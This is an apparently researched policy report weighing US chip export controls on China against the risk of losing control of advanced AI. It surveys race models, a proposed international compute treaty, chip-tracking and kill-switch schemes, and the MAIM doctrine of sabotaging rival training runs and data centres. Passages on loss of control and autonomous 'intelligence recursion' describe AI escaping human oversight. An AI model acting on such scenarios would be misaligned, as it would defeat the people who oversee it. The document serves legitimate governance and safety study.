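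This evidence counts against the critics, because if chip controls provoke a race, four years of them should have produced some sign of one by now, and the critics themselves see little. Perhaps Chinese leaders do not yet take AGI seriously, and the controls will provoke a race once they do. But the controls may also help explain China's restraint. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Lu that it would make little sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on ever more compute when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If a lack of chips is keeping China from racing, getting more of them might lead it to start.

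### The race story and deregulation

The idea of a race with China has also shaped American domestic policy. Lu traces its use since 2017 in congressional testimony, advertisements, lobbying campaigns and company submissions to the government. People have invoked it for very different purposes.

| Year | Who | Claim about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI | It had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions in government funding |
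| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook | It would pull ahead if the United States restricted technologies such as facial recognition | Lighter regulation |
| 2021 | A national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google | Its AI progress "should concern all Americans" | More research and military spending, and tighter controls on chipmaking tools |
| 2024 | A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | A Californian bill on safety testing would let it "take the lead on AI" | Defeat of the bill |
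| 2025 | OpenAI | Its "autocratic, authoritarian AI" must not prevail | Faster data-centre construction and looser copyright rules |
| 2025 | David Sacks, then White House AI adviser | It should run its AI on American chips instead of building its own | More chip exports |

The New Yorker reported Altman's claim, and one official who looked into it concluded that it was a sales pitch. Others probably believed what they said. By Lu's account, fear that China might reach AGI first was also part of the reason for the Biden administration's chip controls, though the official justifications stress military modernisation. Lu discloses that Transformer's main funder, now called Coefficient Giving, also funded two of the research institutes that appear to have influenced those controls, so the article does not favour its funder.

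Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, coined the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. He argues that this makes sense only if the extra speed brings a lasting lead, regulation slows developers down, and the country that gets ahead is safer as a result. He rejects all three assumptions. Against the first, he cites figures published in 2025 that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrinking from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A country that dropped its safety rules to gain a few months would soon lose that lead.

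Abiri gives examples from the United States and China. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI and called its safeguards a threat to American technological leadership. That May the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which supporters said the United States needed to avoid losing to China. The ban never became law. Chinese regulators dropped a planned licensing requirement for all generative AI services in 2023 but kept security assessments and strict content rules. Abiri admits that Beijing's motives are harder to establish because it makes policy in private.

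It is much less clear that chip controls cause deregulation. President Biden imposed strict controls and also issued the executive order on AI safety. President Trump revoked the order and later loosened the controls. Lu reports that the trade association representing Amazon, Meta and Microsoft has opposed stricter chip rules, so the companies that want fewer rules at home often want fewer on exports too. Amodei asks for both strict controls and safety legislation.

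Weak controls might help the case for deregulation more than strong ones. When David Sacks defended Trump's decision to revoke the order, he cited DeepSeek's R1 model as evidence of how competitive the race was. He would have had trouble making that argument if the controls had left China years behind.

The connection is probably looser than the critics suggest. People who argue for chip controls have to persuade politicians that China is a dangerous rival, and anyone can then use that belief to argue against regulation. Samm Sacks, a fellow at the think tank New America, told Lu it was an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

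### Secrecy and shared safety research

Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make AI research more secretive and cooperation on safety harder. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* argues that a government that expects to fight a war with AI weapons will guard its best systems, and knowledge about them, even from third countries that might leak them to the enemy. Outside researchers would then have less chance to find a dangerous flaw, and the public would know less about the risks.

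In 2023 Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park on the safety of frontier models, which began a series of international meetings and led to a network of government AI safety institutes. Triolo thinks no such process can produce rules that everyone accepts unless China takes part, and that American policy has blocked progress towards them. Several leading Chinese AI organisations are on American blacklists, which complicates their participation in international conferences.

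Lu also reports that at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said the new American AI Action Plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. The plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance. The complaint was about the plan's language, though, and a government could keep its chip controls while describing them less aggressively.

Researchers have stayed in contact despite the restrictions. Triolo attended a closed meeting in Paris in February 2025 where China presented its own AI safety institute. Chinese researchers also joined people from OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments' safety institutes at a meeting in Singapore that year on safety research priorities. No leading Chinese AI company attended, a serious gap because these companies build the systems that might escape control.

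Chip controls do not stop anyone from publishing safety research either. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI, so the United States has a reason to share its alignment methods with China even without an agreement. It could do so while keeping every chip control in place. The main difficulty is that some of these methods also make models more useful, and a government that wants the largest possible lead may prefer to keep them secret. To reduce secrecy, Triolo proposes that the whole industry publish its model weights. That would make progress easier to see, but nobody could recall a published model that turned out to be hard to control.

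Supporters of the controls can also reply that the diplomatic damage is already done, because Beijing lost trust in Washington in 2022 and lifting the rules now might not restore it. But the damage may still be changing. In November 2025 both governments suspended restrictions they had announced only weeks before, which suggests that Beijing still responds to new American restrictions and to their removal. It is harder to tell whether its willingness to cooperate on AI safety changes in the same way.

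### Losing influence over Chinese compute

As long as Chinese developers depend on foreign chips, foreign governments have some influence over what they can build. If Washington and Beijing agreed in 2030 to limit the size of training runs, and China still bought its chips abroad, inspectors could compare what China declared with sales records, and the United States could cut off supplies after a violation. Neither would be possible if China made its own chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum regard verification and penalties as central to keeping rivals from breaking an agreement. A chip ban already in force cannot serve as a penalty, although an offer to lift it could still be a reward.

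Many economists expect the controls to strengthen China's chip industry. The Kent Clark Center asked leading economists whether American controls would substantially raise China's presence in the industry over the next ten years. Weighted by their confidence, 63 per cent agreed, 33 per cent were uncertain and 4 per cent disagreed. David Autor of MIT wrote that the change had already begun and that there was "no turning back". Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale said her own research had convinced her that past controls had slowed China. Both could be right, since controls might hold China back for several years and leave it with a larger industry afterwards.

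Chhabra replied that China had chosen independence years before 2022. China had indeed set up a state investment fund for chipmaking by 2014. But he dates the choice to American action against ZTE and Huawei, so on his account an earlier restriction pushed China towards independence, which makes it harder to argue that the later and much broader controls had no such effect.

The push has not quickly ended China's dependence. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Triolo expects the pressure to ease as domestic production grows, so the loss of influence matters most if AGI arrives after the pressure has eased.

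Continued sales would not necessarily preserve this influence, because China knows it is risky to rely on chips that another government might monitor or switch off. In 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over suspected hidden functions in its chips, which the company denied. An analysis published by the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) predicted that China would bar such chips from government and defence purchases and push harder for self-sufficiency, whether or not the suspicion was true. Beijing would have better grounds for suspicion if Congress passed the Chip Security Act, which provides for monitoring of exported chips. Selling China chips that Washington can monitor may therefore push it towards domestic suppliers much as a ban does, though more slowly.

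Better algorithms could weaken this influence too. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run developers will probably be able to build superintelligence on widely available hardware. Controlling advanced chips would then give the US government little influence over Chinese AI, even if China still bought all its advanced chips from American companies.

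## Views that make the answer depend on timing or on who is restricted

Supporters of chip controls mostly expect very capable AI within a few years, while critics who worry about losing influence over Chinese compute are thinking mainly of the years after that. Both could be right about their own period, so some writers think that judging the controls requires first estimating when such systems will arrive. Others care more about which countries and groups the controls restrict. One proposal would impose the same limits on every country, while another would keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states and leave the United States and China to deter each other.

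### If superintelligence is far off

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (February 2026) defends the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. It accepts that a blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been just a few years away and had required the best chips, which only the United States had. Delaying China briefly would then have given the United States a permanent advantage. But the article claims that progress has flattened out. Larger models bring only modest gains, most useful advances are applications such as coding tools, and the Chinese company Zhipu has built a model with similar coding abilities using only Chinese chips. On this view, strict controls would shut American companies out of the top of the world's largest chip market and achieve little.

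Frontier models improved quickly during the rest of 2026, contrary to the claim of a plateau, and by September Amodei thought AI systems were already helping to build their successors. The article's case for looser controls depends on superintelligence being distant, so a reader who accepts its reasoning but expects superintelligence soon should want tighter controls.

Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman base their advice on three questions: whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence, whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is really racing for the frontier. Their *Foreign Affairs* article of January 2026, republished by Kritik Bakış as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, considers two possible answers to each question, which make eight possible worlds. According to Brookings, they would tighten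 controls "to the limits of enforceability" if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing to build it. The last condition is doubtful because Chinese planners say little about AGI.

These arguments are about American advantage, but timing also matters for loss of control. If dangerous systems are decades away, delaying Chinese developers by a few years now does little to keep those systems under control, while a larger Chinese chip industry and worse relations could last until the systems arrive.

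### How long each restriction takes to work

One sceptical argument in online debates about AI risk is that policy on chip production matters little on any timeline. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and needed about five years to start production there. Policies on where chips are made would therefore come too late if very capable AI arrives before about 2028. If AI develops slowly, the argument goes, chips will go wherever they earn the most, through smuggling if necessary, and the countries that use AI well will gain more than those that make the chips. A ban would then raise the price of chips, as a tax does, without stopping the trade.

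This argument is more convincing about factories than about the chips themselves. Analysts of export controls replied that a developer needs 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips and another 6 to 18 months to train a model on them, so a ban on chips could affect Chinese models after one to two and a half years. Restrictions on chipmaking tools take longer, perhaps five years. The sceptic largely accepted this, but still worried that if very capable AI is only a few years away, cooperation between governments may be the best protection against loss of control, and a fight over chips could damage it.

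The controls may also do little if the decisive AI systems arrive almost immediately. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, written when the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, estimated that China had enough chips to match them and could possibly keep up as clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. By 2030, however, a single frontier model might need millions. The controls may therefore have the most effect if the decisive systems arrive around 2030. After that, their effect would shrink as China's own production grew.

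*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* (International Center for Law & Economics, 2025) makes a simpler distinction, based on whether transformative AI arrives in two or three years or in a decade or more. If it arrives in two or three years, controls could limit what China can do with AI. If it arrives later, the center warns, they could backfire by speeding up China's technological independence and might increase the risks around Taiwan. The table applies the same distinction to the risk of losing control of AI.

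| | Tight controls | Loose controls |
|---|---|---|
| **Very capable AI in a few years** | Chinese developers have less compute when it matters most, but cooperation on safety may suffer | More developers can reach the frontier, with less friction between governments |
| **Very capable AI in a decade or more** | China builds its own chip industry sooner, and foreign governments lose influence over its compute | China depends on foreign chips for longer, though probably not permanently |

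Governments have to choose a policy without knowing which row applies, and some mistakes are harder to undo than others. Washington can tighten a loose rule within months, but it cannot recall chips already sold. Keeping a strict rule too long may help create a Chinese chip industry that no later decision can reverse. But a government that waits for proof that superintelligence is close may act too late for a chip ban to affect the models that matter.

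### Limits that bind every country

Restricting only China probably does little to delay superintelligence if American developers are ahead. It makes an American company more likely to build superintelligence first, and American companies still decide how soon that happens. People who think any developer would lose control of superintelligence therefore see little benefit in such restrictions.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, holds this view of the danger and wants a worldwide halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt in other countries, developers there would probably catch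 up in a couple of years. The halt they propose could last for decades.

Their draft treaty would ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual calculations). DeepSeek's R1 used about four times that limit. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives a stricter maximum of 10²³ for post-training, the further training of an existing model.

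To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the world's AI chips. The treaty would require owners to move any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. At half their rated speed, 16 H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a hidden cluster below the limit could not quickly train a banned model. The American remote access rule of November 2026 applies only above 758 H100s, nearly fifty times the treaty's limit.

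Limits on chips would not be enough for long, because better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by about a factor of three each year. After three years, a developer could use one H100 for work that once took 16. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues consider that wrong and perhaps impossible, so they would also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research. They would check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers.

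The United States and China would govern the treaty together through a council that decides unanimously, and a technical body would carry out inspections. Export controls on chips and chipmaking tools would remain but would mainly target countries outside the agreement. Members could also use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyberattacks or military strikes on facilities developing superintelligence. MIRI answers critics who doubt that every country would join by arguing that a coalition in control of advanced chips, factories and cloud access could still detect and deter violations.

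Scher and colleagues admit that neither government is ready to sign such a treaty. It would also require the United States to give up its technological lead. If today's one-sided controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry, they will make the treaty harder to enforce, because each new Chinese factory would be another place to inspect.

### Who would control the chips

dsj, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, fears that severe limits on chips could help create a permanent authoritarian government. He says he advised the US government on chip export controls, and he still considers some of them justified. But he thinks that whoever ran a worldwide system of control over compute would gain enormous power, and that the danger is greater at a time when many democracies are weakening.

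People who favour strict limits often compare AI chips to uranium. dsj objects that uranium has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, and inspectors can check that it is used for power without monitoring the people who use the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and after months of looking, he found no technical way to block only the dangerous uses while protecting other users' privacy.

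Scher and colleagues reply that governments already inspect nuclear sites and control exports, and that narrow powers and multilateral oversight could reduce abuse. They also think the present course is more likely to end in authoritarian rule, because a company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave between one and ten people in charge of it. This argument is hard to reconcile with their view that developers are not on course to solve alignment, since a developer who loses control of superintelligence does not become a dictator. Their better argument is that the halt is worth the risk of abuse because it would prevent human extinction. dsj doubts that extinction is as likely as they think, and he thinks a permanent dictatorship might be worse than no future at all.

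Under the treaty's voting rule, each government could veto the council's decisions, so neither could easily use the system against the other, but the veto would do little to protect people from their own government. The powers over researchers may be the most open to abuse, because the research limits would require officials to track what particular people are working on, while the chip limit would exempt most household computers.

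### Denying chips to dangerous actors without racing

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) reject both a voluntary halt and an American project to build superintelligence first. They expect a halt to fail because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and because no country could check what others were doing in secret. They also expect an American project to provoke an attack, because China could see the project from space and would be threatened whether it succeeded or lost control of the superintelligence.

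Instead, they want governments to keep AI chips away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. Their plan for compute security treats advanced chips like enriched uranium. A seller would need a licence that named the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers. Officials would use visits to data centres and tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips were still there, and would confirm that discarded chips had been put out of use. Chips could also use signal delays to determine which country they were in, and shut down if moved across a forbidden border. A chip might need regular permission to keep running, or connect only to other approved chips. They do not expect these measures to stop all smuggling.

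*Superintelligence Strategy* expresses the hope that China will guard its own chips for the same reason the United States wants Russia to keep track of its nuclear material, but the same system could be used against China. The paper's example of smuggling is a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and secretly sends them to China. An opinion article on the strategy, TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, calls for stronger chip export controls and lists "strategic advantage" among the purposes of deterrence, so a policy meant to keep chips from terrorists could easily become a way to preserve an American lead.

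"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes that the great powers deter one another with threats of sabotage. It calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government that saw a rival trying to dominate through AI would begin with espionage. It could then corrupt the rival's training runs, attack the power supply or cooling of its data centres and, in the extreme case, bomb the data centres. The paper recommends that governments make their warnings clear, build data centres far from cities and allow some inspection, to keep such an attack from starting a war.

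*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that the threat of sabotage should above all deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people. A developer might run 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working a hundred times as fast as a person. Even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of development would fit into a year, and people would have little time to notice and correct mistakes. The paper describes loss of control as the likely result. If the threat of sabotage kept governments from trying this, it would reduce that risk in both the United States and China.

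Oscar Delaney, in IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims: China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence, China will therefore resort to sabotage, and the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. If all three are true, the United States will not build superintelligence alone. Delaney separates this prediction from the recommendation that both countries advance slowly under the continuing threat of sabotage. The prediction could be correct even if the standoff is too dangerous to recommend.

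### Whether threats of sabotage would work

*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several published criticisms of MAIM. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND argue that a country that stops its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so the threat of sabotage gives it little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can still help, because a determined government would have to spend money protecting its data centres and might choose less risky methods if its rivals tied their threats to the most dangerous ones. This is a reasonable answer, but it claims less than *Superintelligence Strategy*, which presented MAIM as a possible route to a stalemate that might postpone superintelligence. The reply defends MAIM as useful even if it fails to prevent superintelligence.

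David Abecassis, who worked on MIRI's draft treaty, points out that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, which would leave rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections suggest it would take months or years, and that governments could agree on earlier warning signs if it turned out to be faster. Recognising the start may be harder than they suggest. They define a recursion as fully autonomous research, but if AI systems take over research gradually, as Amodei's account suggests, a foreign government would have to judge from outside when people had stopped directing the work.

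Jason Ross Arnold similarly objects that governments can see little of each other's progress and may be caught off guard. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence carries this danger, and that MAIM at least adds inspections and clearer warnings. That is true if governments adopt the whole package, but a government that adopted only the threats would have a justification for attacking on poor intelligence.

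Chip controls could support or undermine this kind of deterrence. Controls that keep large numbers of chips from terrorists and reckless governments leave fewer groups to watch and deter. But if Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a superpower will not accept a large disadvantage in AI, controls meant to give the United States the largest possible lead would make China more likely to attack American data centres.

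## What models of technology races predict

Whether a larger lead makes a race safer depends partly on how the country or company that is behind responds. Researchers have used game theory to study this question for AI since at least 2013. They describe a race as a game in which each player's best choice depends on what the others do, and look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own. These models almost never include an export control, but they do include a lead, some degree of hostility between the players and sometimes a price for compute, all of which a restriction could change.

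### A lead and a degree of hostility

Most later work builds on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), published in *AI and Society* in 2016. In their model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with probability *s*.

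A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds a rival's safe win. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins as long as the win is safe, and if *e* is 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can win only by choosing slightly less than *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s* and that success is worth 1 − *e* to the runner-up. The runner-up therefore gains by undercutting the leader when

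*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*),

which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. So the leader can afford a safety level of Δ/*e* (or 1, if Δ/*e* is larger than 1), which is also the result in the paper. The leader still wins the race, but it drops some precautions to keep the runner-up from overtaking it.

The numbers below are an illustration of what a restriction might do. They are not estimates.

| | Lead Δ | Enmity *e* | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
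|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the restriction | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The lead widens | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| The lead widens and enmity rises to 0.75 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The lead widens and enmity rises to 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |

In this model, until the leader reaches complete safety, the risk depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity. A restriction that increases the lead by 50% reduces the risk unless it also increases enmity by 50% or more. Supporters and critics of chip controls could both accept the model and disagree only about whether controls increase the lead or enmity by a larger percentage. That disagreement would be hard to settle with data because enmity has no obvious unit of measurement.

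Since enmity (*e*) cannot exceed 1 in this model, a leader with a Δ of 1 or more can choose complete safety however hostile its rival is. The rival could not close a lead of that size even by abandoning every precaution. The effect of a lead therefore depends on how it compares with the time that precautions take. If complete safety took the year or two that Amodei wants for safety work, the Chinese lag of about seven months would be a Δ of roughly 0.3 to 0.6. This conversion is loose, and Amodei doesn't claim that two years would make AI completely safe, but the estimate suggests that the current lead is in the range where enmity matters.

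### More teams and more information

The danger usually grows with the number of teams, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. The table below uses the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with each team's capability a random number between 0 and 1. "Unknown" means a team does not know even its own capability.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
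| Enmity 1, capabilities unknown | 50% | 80% |
| Enmity 1, capabilities known | 67% | 83% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities unknown | 0% | 60% |
| Enmity 0.5, capabilities known | 42% | 67% |

This supports the claim that having fewer developers at the frontier reduces risk, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Extra teams can then make the race safer, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites more recent support for the claim from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more companies shifts its resources towards speed.

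In the model with known capabilities, however, how safely the leader acts depends only on its lead over the runner-up. If the runner-up is another American developer, holding Chinese developers back doesn't change that lead, and the leader takes the same risks as before.

In the table, teams that know each other's capabilities always take more risk on average than teams that know nothing, because a leader that sees a close rival cuts its precautions. This could be read as an argument against tracking exported chips or making cloud companies report their Chinese customers, since both reveal how much compute a rival has.

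Later models suggest the opposite. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager found that revealing capabilities reduces risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make it harder for two companies to keep to a slower pace. The effect of information seems to depend too much on the details of each model to guide policy.

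### Laggards that can still win

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the runner-up never wins and matters only because the leader worries about it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models a race in which the state that is behind might gamble and succeed. They finished the draft a month after the first American chip rule and mention the rule in the introduction, but do not include it in the model.

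In one model, two states compete to be the first to use a technology that would give one of them a lasting military or political advantage. Each has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In each period, it has a fixed chance of moving up a level and can either deploy the technology or wait. A state that deploys at level 2 faces a trade-off between safety and performance. It can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or a weaker version that it understands better and that is less likely to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can use it without risk. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −*e*, and a disaster lowers both states' payoffs by 1.

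A state that is level with its rival has a fair chance of winning with a weaker, safer version of the technology. A trailing state can build only a version that it barely understands, so it must either gamble on that version or wait and probably lose. It gambles if it greatly fears losing and its older technology has a decent chance of working. The leader may then take more risks too, to win before the trailing state causes a disaster. In these conditions, total risk falls if the trailing state catches up. If enmity is moderate, or the trailing state's technology is too poor to win with, that state waits and a gap is safer than a tie.

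Stafford and colleagues compare this to a footrace. Runners who are neck and neck have little reason to risk cheating, and runners who are far behind give up. Runners who are somewhat behind but could still win by cheating are the most tempted to do it.

For chip controls, this would make a moderate gap more dangerous than a small or very large one. A control that leaves Chinese developers several months behind with strong models could create such a frustrated but capable laggard, while one that leaves them many years behind might not. The authors warn against drawing a general rule from this about widening or closing gaps. They think governments may do better to reduce enmity, since doing so never increases the risk in their model.

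They also found that safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, both states always deploy their most powerful versions if each attempt has less than about a 17 per cent chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20 per cent, both wait as long as one is behind. Research that cut the risk of each attempt from 21 to 16 per cent would therefore make a disaster more likely overall. Safety research backfires less at higher enmity, because states deploy the dangerous versions anyway. The finding complicates the proposal to share alignment methods with China while keeping the chip controls, since either government might respond to a partial improvement in safety by using a system it would otherwise have left alone.

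*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models each country's choice between racing to superintelligence and pausing. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence. The capability gap in the model includes computing power, so a chip control would widen it. The probability that the winner causes a catastrophe is 15 per cent if it raced and zero if it paused.

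A country pauses, provided its rival does too, if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *L* − 1.

*C* is the cost of losing control of superintelligence, relative to the benefit of a safe win. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and *s* is the safety level of a country that races, which the paper sets at 0.85. *B* measures how much racing improves a country's chances, and *L* is the country's chance of losing if both make the same choice. A wider gap lowers *L* for the leader and raises it for the laggard, so the leader becomes more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. The threshold for pausing while the rival races is similar but higher.

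The table uses these formulas with the paper's most hostile setting (*W* = 1) and its lower level of uncertainty about the technology, assuming that both countries consider loss of control twice as bad as a safe win is good. The gap is on a different scale from the lead in *Racing to the Precipice*.

| Gap | Leader | Laggard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pauses if the other country does | Pauses if the other country does | 0 if both pause, 15% if both race |
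| 0.1 | Races, because the laggard does | Races whatever the leader does | 15% |
| 0.2 | Pauses whatever the laggard does | Races whatever the leader does | About 6% |

If two evenly matched countries would have raced anyway, a restriction that widens the gap to 0.2 reduces the risk from 15 to 6 per cent. But if they could have agreed to pause, the same restriction raises the risk from zero to 6 per cent, and a weaker one that widens the gap only to 0.1 raises it to 15 per cent. At a gap of 0.2, the laggard would join a pause only if it considered loss of control at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. The exact figures mean little, but they show how much the case for controls depends on what diplomacy could have achieved without them.

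### The price of compute

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) comes closer to modeling chip controls because it includes a price for compute. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance. The paper studies subsidies, not export controls, but a chip ban is a little like a higher price for one side, because Chinese developers still get smuggled or rented chips at extra cost.

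If identical developers all pay the same price for compute, a higher price makes a disaster less likely only if θ > α/β, where α and β measure how strongly safety and performance respond to extra compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as its performance improves. Multiplying a developer's compute for both purposes by *k* multiplies the odds of avoiding a disaster by *k* to the power α − θβ. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling compute multiplies those odds by about 0.84, so scarcer chips would make a disaster less likely. If θ is 0.5 instead, doubling compute multiplies the odds by about 1.19, and scarcer chips would make a disaster more likely. Nobody knows which case is closer to how future AI systems will behave.

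When developers pay different prices for compute, the risk of disaster can rise or fall depending on the size of the difference. A large enough subsidy to one developer makes a disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can spend its cheap compute on safety. A moderate subsidy can make a disaster more likely, partly because the developer without it does less on safety to keep up. Jensen and colleagues warn against judging moderate measures by the effects of extreme ones.

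In this model, a huge subsidy is safe partly because it gives the leader nearly free compute for safety work. A chip ban weakens the rival but does not provide that compute. At most, American developers could buy some of the chips that China would have bought, and they could use them just as easily for performance as for safety.

The model weakens the case for controls that rests on American developers being more careful. If being careful means believing that safety is hard to achieve, helping the careful developer is reliably better only if the difference in beliefs is large and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it means expecting a disaster to do more harm, helping the less careful developer is often better, because a careless developer drops its precautions when it falls behind, while a careful one keeps most of them. These claims have been checked numerically at many parameter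 values but not proved. They are enough to show that keeping the careful developer ahead need not be the safest policy.

### Whether countries race at all

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), examines when two countries can both refrain from accelerating. The country that develops AGI first gets a benefit *A*, and the other gets a smaller benefit *B* from adopting it later. If either accelerates, both lose *c* because of the added danger. A country that keeps to a normal pace while its rival accelerates still has a probability *x*, below one half, of developing AGI first.

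If both keep to a normal pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that breaks ranks raises its chance by 0.5 − *x*. The race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

If *c* is larger, neither country wants to accelerate as long as the other holds back. But a country that expects its rival to accelerate will always accelerate too, because it will face the danger anyway. So even when the risks are large enough for cooperation, each country needs a way to check what the other is doing.

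The report mentions export controls only as background, but they could change both the size of the prize and the chance of winning it. Suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 4, *x* is 0.3 and *c* is 1.5. Breaking ranks raises a country's chance of winning by 0.2, which is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. This is less than *c*, so cooperation can hold. If restrictions convince China that it would be shut out of AI developed in the United States, *B* might fall to 2 for China. Breaking ranks would then be worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, enough to make China race. But a shortage of chips might also mean that accelerating improves China's chance of winning by only 0.1. Breaking ranks would then be worth 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, and China would again prefer to hold back if the United States did. This example goes beyond the published model, which treats both countries alike.

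In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the danger is already large enough to justify cooperation. They reason that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, which is the usual reason for racing, then a race could also lead to war or loss of control.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round until one develops AGI. Cooperation can then last if a breach would lead to permanent competition and each country would lose enough from that. This works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and cooperation brings large benefits in the meantime. Controls already in force reduce those benefits, and so reduce what a country would lose by breaking an agreement.

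*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, starts from a gloomier result. In its model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Repeated rounds and the possibility of a first strike make matters worse. The prospects for cooperation improve when the model includes risks that accumulate over time, such as misalignment and the spread of dangerous systems.

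*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) may be the model most favourable to supporters of controls. In it, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady rate that they cannot change. In one equilibrium, the follower always races, while the leader races until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until either the research or its rival catches up. If chip controls halved the follower's speed, a leader that was six months of full-speed work ahead could pause for a year instead of six months. However, both companies have the same top speed in the model, so a version with controls might have different equilibria.

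### Simulations that include the controls

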